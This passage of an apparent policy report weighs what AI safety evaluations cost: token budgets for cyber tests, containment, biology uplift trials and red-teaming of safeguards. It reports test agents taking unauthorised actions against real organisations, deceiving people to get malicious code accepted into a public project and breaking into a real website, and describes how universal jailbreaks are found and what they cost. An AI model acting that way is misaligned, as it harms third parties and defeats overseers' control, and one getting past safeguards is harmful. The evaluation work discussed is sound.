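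The right token limit also depends on the threat model. At $1.20 per million tokens, an attempt costs up to about $3 under the 2.5-million limit and about $60 under the 50-million limit. A lone criminal can afford $60, so a model's failure on a $3 budget doesn't show that it would be safe in that person's hands.

AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, suggest also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $60 each and two succeed, each success costs $300. This figure usually falls as the budget grows, then rises as attempts that won't succeed keep running. The budget at which it is lowest suggests how much a cost-conscious attacker would spend, though a hostile state might spend much more.

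### All the tasks, or only the hard ones?

AISI still uses the low limit to track progress, because without it recent models succeed so often that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. A low limit therefore keeps an ageing test suite useful for longer, provided that nobody uses the results to rule out danger.

An evaluator could run all 78 tasks at the low limit and only a few hard ones at the high limit. Ten attempts at each of the six longest tasks, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 3 billion tokens and cost up to $3,600. Adding the low-limit run would bring the total to at most $5,940, about an eighth of the $46,800 maximum for running all 78 tasks at the high limit.

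That comparison makes the cheaper plan look better than it is. Running everything at the high limit would cost about $7,800 on average, so the plan could save at most the cost of a little over a week of one employee's time. At AISI's prices, it is simpler to run the whole suite at 50 million tokens and read the low-limit scores off the curve. The cheaper plan makes more sense if tokens cost several times as much, or if each attempt needs hundreds of millions of them.

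Which tasks the evaluator counts as hard matters more. For the newest models, the six longest tasks would have been a poor choice, because Mythos Preview had already solved all six at the low limit and GPT-5.5 had solved five of them on every attempt. The money would be better spent on tasks that the model being tested fails at the low limit, and on tasks longer than any in the suite.

AISI's two simulated attacks are examples of longer tasks. Ten attempts at each, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most $2,400 at $1.20 per million tokens. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the attacker started with a foothold inside, so a success does not show that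 a model could break into a well-protected company. A government would still learn much more from it than from another perfect score on a shorter task.

Some tasks are already too long for these limits. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens, which costs $1,200 at $1.20 per million.

### Finding the smallest useful budget

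AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests. The idea is to raise the budget until a model's reach, the range of tasks it can solve at all, stops growing. In the benchmark study, a task counted towards a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success was not enough.

AISI has not given budgets for particular tests, but an evaluator can already apply the idea by doubling the limit on unsolved tasks until a doubling brings no new solutions. But scores can level off for several reasons. The software may time out, or the model may lose track of its earlier work. On the simulated corporate attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score because it had few steps left to complete. Reading some of the failed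 attempts should help an evaluator identify the cause.

Forecasting could save more compute. In AISI's tests, success rates rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so an evaluator could run a test with a small budget and extrapolate. If the score rises by 4 points per doubling up to 10 million tokens, the forecast for 50 million tokens is about 9 points higher than the score at 10 million.

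Jorgensen and colleagues' statistical method could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens each. The full evaluation runs each of 107 tasks five times, and could use nearly 27 billion tokens at 50 million per run. But small tests can mislead, because the smooth trend in performance is an average over many tasks, and a model tends to solve each task at a different number of tokens. It is also hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

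A low-compute run can therefore help an evaluator decide which models to test fully. So far, nobody has shown that such a run can rule out a particular attack at a compute budget the evaluator hasn't tried. AISI lists forecasting from lower-compute runs as an open question.

Evaluators can also save on repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that stops repeating a task when its estimated success rate is precise enough or has stabilised. In tests on public benchmarks, the tool saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Those savings came from a design of 200 questions repeated ten times, according to the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*. The benchmarks were ordinary question sets rather than long agentic tasks, and tests with fewer repeats have less to cut. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool recommends collecting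 more data, since one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the tool saved 57% of the 780 attempts, the average bill would fall by about $4,400.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

The token bill doesn't include the cost of containment, which means keeping the agent from affecting anything outside the test. In a realistic cyber test, a capable model gets hacking tools and a hard goal, often with the developer's safeguards switched off. In 2026, agents in several such tests reached real systems.

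AISI's *Incident Report* covers one of the tests, in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

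AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but had not told them what they must not use it for. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, although some agents overstepped even with correct instructions. AISI had no system to monitor the test in real time. General security monitoring detected the activity three days after it began, and AISI then stopped the runs within an hour.

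Irregular's tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected (OpenAI, 2026). A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario.

Larger budgets probably make containment more important, because they give an agent more time to look for unintended routes through hard tasks. The 10 of AISI's 122 runs that went wrong came from one unusual evaluation, so they don't establish a general rate. But even at a hundredth of that rate, and if incidents were independent, a test with 780 attempts would have nearly an even chance of at least one, so an evaluator cannot rely on such behaviour being rare.

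AISI is changing its cyber tests to include network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. It will also require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI said it would review how outside testers handle login credentials, when they must stop a test, and whom they must notify. An evaluator that restricts the internet could supply approved tools inside the test, but if the model failed, the result would again be only a lower bound on its ability.

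None of these organisations has published what its precautions cost. If containment took two full-time engineers, they would cost $700,000 a year at IFP's rate, as much as CAISSI's estimated compute budget and 15 times the maximum bill for the 78-task test. For a small evaluator, containment may therefore be a bigger obstacle than paying for tokens. An evaluator needs most of these precautions even for ten attempts at one dangerous task, so it makes sense to build one secure environment and use it for every agentic test.

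An incident also delays testing. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that Irregular paused the affected tests and that Anthropic stopped all external testing, then resumed it. On October 1, two months after its incident, AISI said it still had security work to do. For an American evaluator with up to 30 days of access to a new model, a one-month pause could use up the entire window.

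## When does a study with human participants repay its cost?

An uplift study is worth its cost when the danger depends on what people can do with a model, cheaper tests cannot rule that danger out, and the result arrives in time to affect a decision. The risk from biological weapons often meets the first two conditions. Models now beat experts on written virology tests, but making a virus also takes weeks of careful work by hand, which a written test cannot measure. The third condition is harder to meet, because a study takes months and new models appear every few weeks.

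### What an uplift study measures

Researchers running an uplift study usually assign people at random to a group with the model or a control group without it. They often report the result as a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed without it

If 15% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

A high benchmark score can overstate the danger, either because people could have found the same help with a search engine or because they don't know how to get that help from the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only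 the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet.

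For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came in for four hours a day and worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and included basic skills such as keeping cells alive. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group used laptops and a network that blocked AI tools. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

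Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, but its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

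In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all, and they probably did not triple the chance of success.

### Why so few completions matter

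A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Only five people in the internet group completed them, so about 13 in the AI group would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant.

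The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. Doubling the odds would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12.4%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17.5%. So the trial would usually have missed a near-doubling of the number of novices who could do this work.

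That weakness limits how reassuring the main result can be. In the earlier worked example, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and precautions were worthwhile above 5%. If the test had a sensitivity of 0.36 and a specificity of 0.95, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 7%, so the evaluator would still take precautions. If the sensitivity were 0.73 and the specificity unchanged, a clean result would lower the chance to about 3%, and the evaluator could skip them. The main comparison is therefore useful if a model counts as dangerous only when it triples the odds, but not if doubling them is enough.

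By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 315 people per group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. At an illustrative wage of $25 an hour, pay alone for the extra participants would come to about $1.8 million, nearly as much as the whole original trial cost.

A study costs less if it records how far each participant gets instead of only counting those who finish. Nearly all participants make some progress, even when very few finish, so measuring progress provides information that a count of completions leaves out. But the evaluator has to decide in advance how much progress would be alarming, because someone who gets halfway through making a virus has not made one but may be more likely to finish with a few more months.

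### Did the models fail, or did the novices?

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that is hard to convey in writing. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models may not help novices much more.

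In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation for part of the result. They and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose their materials on a computer before starting the practical work.

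In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may also have been better at the practical work, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice.

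Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, so the original result will go out of date quickly. If novices failed partly because of the wrong advice, a trial with current models could show a larger effect.

The way participants used AI may also have held them back. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though pictures could have helped them troubleshoot an experiment. However, the heaviest users did not do significantly better on the cell task. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use the models well, which is one reason Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

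### How far the result changed people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results, then asked again after they had seen them. This is a rare direct measure of how much a test taught people. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

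| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated them the most, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The gap between the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

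Forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

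The trial surprised most forecasters, but more than half of those who answered again did not lower their estimate of the risk. That is reasonable, because an outbreak depends on more than novices' laboratory skills. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a motive, and the forecasts included accidental laboratory leaks. Forecasters also saw one another's predictions in the second survey, so the trial may not explain all of the change in their estimates.

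The forecasters would have changed their estimates more if the trial had shown a large benefit from AI. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues had traced some of the failures to mistakes that newer models avoid.

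### What was the trial worth?

These forecasts give a rough way to value such a trial. Suppose the trial will find either no clear uplift, which puts the outbreak risk at 0.2%, or a fivefold uplift, which puts it at 0.7%. An initial estimate of 0.3% then implies a 20% chance of the fivefold result, because (20% × 0.7%) + (80% × 0.2%) = 0.3%.

Suppose too that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and that stronger safeguards on all advanced models would prevent one in ten such outbreaks. The safeguards would be worth $200 million if the risk is 0.2%, $300 million if it is 0.3% and $700 million if it is 0.7%. The value of the trial depends on what they cost:

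| Cost of safeguards | Without a trial | After no clear uplift | After fivefold uplift | Value of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100M | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | $0 |
| $250M | Adopt | Skip | Adopt | $40M |
| $500M | Skip | Skip | Adopt | $40M |
| $800M | Skip | Skip | Skip | $0 |

In the middle two rows, the trial is worth about 20 times its $1.9 million price. Even with a 10% chance that the decision-maker would use the result, the trial would be worth $4 million. If the safeguards cost only $100 million, the government should adopt them without waiting for a trial.

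The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the middle half of individual forecasts before the trial ranged from 0.005% to 1%. But whatever the exact numbers, the trial is worth most when the decision would be close without it, as in the earlier worked example.

### Keeping up with new models

Righetti points out, in the article for METR that also gave the trial's price, that four frontier models launched during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group new models as they came out, including GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore describes a changing mix of models. When they published it in February 2026, even the newest of those models was six months old.

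No evaluator could run a trial like this in 30 days of pre-release access. Righetti suggests running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the benchmarks that evaluators run on new models between trials. For example, if a trial finds little uplift from a model that scores 50% on a benchmark, an evaluator can be fairly relaxed about a new model that scores 52%. But the trial doesn't cover a model that scores 80%, so the evaluator should stop relying on the old result.

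This works only if the benchmark is not saturated, because two models near the maximum score may give novices very different amounts of help. An evaluator would need to choose or build harder benchmarks before the trial starts and run them on the models that participants use.

Righetti adds the condition that release decisions must be reversible to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds a problem with a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Open-weight models don't meet this condition because a developer cannot recall them. A trial of the best closed models can still serve as an early warning, though, because open models tend to reach similar abilities some months later. Righetti also makes an exception when the stakes between trials are too high or the wait is too long.

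An evaluator could also enrol new participants continuously and let them use each new model as it appears. Righetti raises this option for periods when a government needs constant evidence. It would occupy a laboratory and its staff all year, but the evaluator would not have to assemble a new team for every trial.

Comparing two models directly may be quicker than comparing AI with no AI. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

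A public evaluator could use the same design to update an earlier trial. If novices do no better with a new model than with one from the last trial, the old result probably still applies. If they do much better, a new trial with a control group is justified. The design cannot show how dangerous either model is compared with a search engine. The evaluator would also need a task from the threat domain it is assessing, because a speed-up in programming is weak evidence of a speed-up in laboratory work.

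### Novices or experts?

One argument for studying novices is that there are many of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people. If 200,000 of its citizens had doctorates in biology, the expected number among them would be 0.2. The two groups would pose the same total risk only if a would-be attacker with a doctorate were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as one without.

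Novices are also easier to study. Hong and colleagues could set a simple limit on experience and expect random assignment to produce two similar groups. Their trial showed how much novices can do without AI, which settled part of an old argument. Righetti expects that baseline to make later results easier to interpret.

One reason to study experts is that people with scientific training have tried such attacks before. Some worked on the weapons of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experts also know what to ask a model and can tell when it is wrong, so a new ability should help them first. If governments wait for novices to succeed in a trial, trained people may already have had the same help for a year or more.

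Righetti thinks studies of expert teams are essential but will be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is to design something new, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous.

Experts differ from one another much more than novices do, so a small trial could give a misleading result because one group happened to get the better scientists. A crossover study reduces this problem by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI to their performance on a similar task without it. Half of the experts use AI for the first task and half for the second, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The main weakness is that experts who use AI first may remember what they learned from the model and use it in the task without AI.

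The choice of participants should depend on the decision the study will inform. A study of novices suits decisions about what the general public may use, including whether to release a model's weights. If a developer wants to let vetted scientists use a model without the usual safeguards, a study of experts is more relevant. For an early warning, the best participants may be people in between, such as biology graduates who have worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. They are much easier to recruit than senior virologists, and they need less help from a model than novices do.

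### Designing a useful study

A small study can find problems with a design before an evaluator pays for a larger study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a standard three-day procedure, five using ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five using only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure on the first attempt.

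With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. After second attempts, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the control group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people and conditions vary too much, and that a detailed record of where participants get stuck is more useful. They recommend dividing the work into segments and having every participant attempt each one, even after failing the one before, so that researchers can see which steps AI makes easier.

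They are right about the segments, which would have helped in the Active Site trial, where people had to finish some tasks before starting others. But they are wrong to give up on statistical comparison, which an evaluator advising on an expensive precaution still needs. A minister will want to know whether the model made a difference, and detailed observations of ten people cannot rule out luck. A pilot like this is useful for choosing the task and estimating how many people will finish it, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows the problems a wrong estimate causes.

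Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, six of which were mainly about biology. The studies had a median of 110 participants. Several of the difficulties they described affect whether a study is worth paying for:

- People often want to know how dangerous a model will be after users have had a few years to get better with it. A study measures how well people use it now.
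- A study covers only one way of causing harm. Finding no uplift there does not rule out the others.
- Developers sometimes change a model without announcing it. One researcher saw the same model start refusing far more requests.
- The control group can cheat. In a drug trial, patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but nearly everyone can open a chatbot. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to some use of AI.
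- Researchers cannot rerun a study on a new model, as they can with a benchmark, without recruiting new people.

A public evaluator can fix some of these problems more easily than most researchers can. In its access agreement, it can ask a developer to keep one version of a model available for the whole study. It can share tasks with other governments' institutes, which would spread the cost of designing and piloting them. The practitioners also suggested having AI agents attempt the tasks before people do, to find unclear instructions cheaply, though agents may not make the same mistakes as people.

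On November 24, 2026, CAISSI released the first public draft of US guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026, SP 2400-801). Comments are open until February 22, so an evaluator planning a trial for 2027 has time to propose changes based on its own design.

In cyber, agentic tests cost far less than uplift studies. Some models can already complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack alone, so watching volunteers do it with a model's help would add little to an evaluator's estimate of the worst case. A human study is more useful for the parts of an attack that the simulation leaves out, such as first getting into the network or avoiding active defenders. Realism is difficult here too, and one practitioner running a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that nobody will care how much uplift the study finds if the simulated environment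 isn't realistic enough.

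## How much expert red-teaming is enough?

An evaluator has done enough red-teaming when another day of testing would be unlikely to change its advice. That point comes early for a badly protected model, which an expert may break in ten minutes. Thousands of hours may not be enough for the best-protected models, so an evaluator has to decide in advance how much effort it wants a model's safeguards to withstand.

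### What red-teaming adds to a capability test

Capability tests, often run with the safeguards off, show how a model could help an attacker, while red-teaming the safeguards shows whether an attacker could get that help from the released version. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

A model's capability score is a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

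Once the safeguards fail, an attacker may be able to use nearly all of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated searches found. With blocking off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after OpenAI improved the safeguards, it never succeeded.

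Capability tests should usually come first, because if one has already cleared the model, breaking its safeguards would not change the decision.

### How long experts take

More compute allows more attempts, but somebody has to think of new approaches and work out why the last one failed. Few people are good at this, and a second specialist may have to judge whether the model's answer would help an attacker. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee per year, an hour of expert time costs about $170.

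AISI tested whether two models, released six months apart, would help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Getting past the second model's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new technique. The cost in staff time rose from about $30 to $1,200.

A single model can also be better protected against some threats than others. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get help with other harmful requests. An evaluator that tests only the best-defended threat could therefore overestimate the model's protection against the rest.

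In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With GPT-5.6, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards over several rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber in every round, often within hours. It could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on what the system was blocking. Outsiders lack this access and would probably take longer.

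Claude Fable 5's safeguards were much harder to break. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June 2026 launch and found no universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Even 2,000 hours is about a year's work for one employee, which is more than a small evaluator could spend on one model's safeguards.

### Deciding when to stop

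By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Another successful jailbreak would therefore change few decisions, though the time experts needed to find it might still affect some.

Suppose an evaluator decides to recommend a delay if an expert can find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. The expert stops after finding one or after 40 hours, so the test costs at most $6,800. The right time limit depends on the threat model. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, so safeguards that last 40 expert hours might stop a lone amateur but not a hostile state.

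If the aim is to help the developer fix the safeguards, the team should continue after the first success and plot how many new weaknesses it finds per expert hour. This table shows an illustrative case:

| Expert hours | New weaknesses found | Cost per new weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–20 | 5 | $680 |
| 21–40 | 2 | $1,700 |
| 41–60 | 1 | $3,400 |
| 61–80 | 0 | More than $3,400 |

The team should stop when finding the next weakness would probably cost more than it is worth, or when the same hours would find more on another model. To help decide, the team can count the weaknesses that only one successful attack has exploited. If there are 3 of these among 30 successful attacks, there is about a 10% chance that the next successful attack will exploit a new weakness, according to a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed.

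When a red team stops finding new problems, it may only have run out of ideas. Before stopping, the evaluator can give a new tester or an automated tool a few hours with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits.

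### What a clean result can prove

If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 random attacks all fail, attacks of that kind probably succeed less than 1% of the time. This result is much weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attacker who can choose what to try.

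In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. They assembled 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one threat domain. None of the 1,000 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, this suggests that fewer than 0.3% of all such combinations are universal. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so a rate just below 0.3% could still leave about 300,000 universal attacks, and an attacker needs only one.

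Attackers also don't choose at random. An experienced red-teamer selected another 500 combinations, with these results for the two weaker models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |

The expert's choices succeeded 12 times as often against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini.

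Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They estimate with 95% confidence that if their random search could find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the search would cost at least $14,200. Yet AISI broke the GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round before launch, and eight hours of an expert's time costs less than a tenth of that. The comparison is rough because AISI had privileged access and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. Still, the $14,200 estimate doesn't establish a minimum cost for a skilled attacker.

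A similar rule applies to hours. If a team finds nothing in T hours, the average time to a success is at least T ÷ 3 with 95% confidence, so 40 hours without a success show only that the average is at least about 13 hours. This assumes that the chance of success is the same in every hour, but attackers learn. Once somebody publishes a technique, the next attacker may need only minutes, as AISI's expert did with the first of its two models.

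### Staff, contractors, contests and automation

The next table compares four ways to attack a model's safeguards. The staff and contractor costs use IFP's rate, and the contractor cost assumes four firms with two people each.

| Who attacks | Cost | Secrecy | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government staff | About $170 an hour | Strongest, since staff can hold security clearances | Deep, but on few models |
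| Contractors | About $230,000 a month | Depends on the contract | More people and a wider range of skills |
| Prize contest | The prize, plus running the contest and checking entries | Weakest | Many attackers, but the sponsor cannot direct them |
| Automated search | $58 to $278 per universal jailbreak on the two weaker models | Strong if the evaluator runs it | Thousands of variations, mostly on known techniques |

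Contractors can start quickly if they already know a developer's models. The four firms that tested GPT-5.6 worked for more than a month and had long relationships with OpenAI. But a firm that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Some firms also work for both developers and public bodies. FAR.AI leads a consortium building chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests for the EU AI Office and has also worked with developers, according to its page *Model Evaluation*. A public evaluator should ask contractors about such ties before hiring them.

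Contests can attract many more people than an evaluator could employ. In the bounty programme described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants tried to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten. Another contest, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, giving the company a chance to fix problems before the public could exploit them.

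If a $20,000 prize attracted 2,000 hours of attempts, the sponsor would pay $10 an hour, a small fraction of the cost of staff. But contestants may give up if they think they can't win, so the sponsor needs to record their hours before drawing conclusions from a lack of winners. Contests are a poor choice when a correct answer would be dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen.

Automated searches can be very expensive against strong safeguards, though they are cheap against weak ones. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an illustrative $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, more than the $0.7 million a year the American center would have for compute under IFP's ratios.

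### How far automation replaces people

AISI already automates some of this work. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But the evidence from that summer is mixed. AISI's red team kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours.

OpenAI's automated searches found jailbreaks for Astra, while the four firms found none that qualified. The measured part of OpenAI's effort took about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the compute used by the attacking models. The results aren't a fair comparison of people and machines, because the firms also used automated methods and had less access to Astra. OpenAI's searches could use the model's private reasoning and internal safeguard policies. The firms' access was more limited, though it included feedback on which safeguards had blocked them.

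Timm and colleagues found that random search and the expert's choices ranked the combinations of model and threat in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that an evaluator can use automation to find where safeguards are weakest and rely on experts to measure how weak they are.

People also have to check the scoring. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgments and found that it missed 58 of 246 successful jailbreaks (24%) and counted 8 of 354 failures as successes. Neither the grader nor the human check assessed whether the model's answers were accurate, so an evaluator would still need a chemist or a virologist to judge the danger.

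A small evaluator should run an automated search first. If the search finds a universal jailbreak for $58, the evaluator has little reason to spend expert hours proving that the safeguards are weak. Tiered testing makes the search cheaper. In Timm and colleagues' estimates, trying each attack on eight requests before testing it fully cut the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by a factor of about 5 to 11.

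### When a finding loses its value

A developer can make a red-teaming finding out of date within weeks by changing its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new classifier, an automated filter, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

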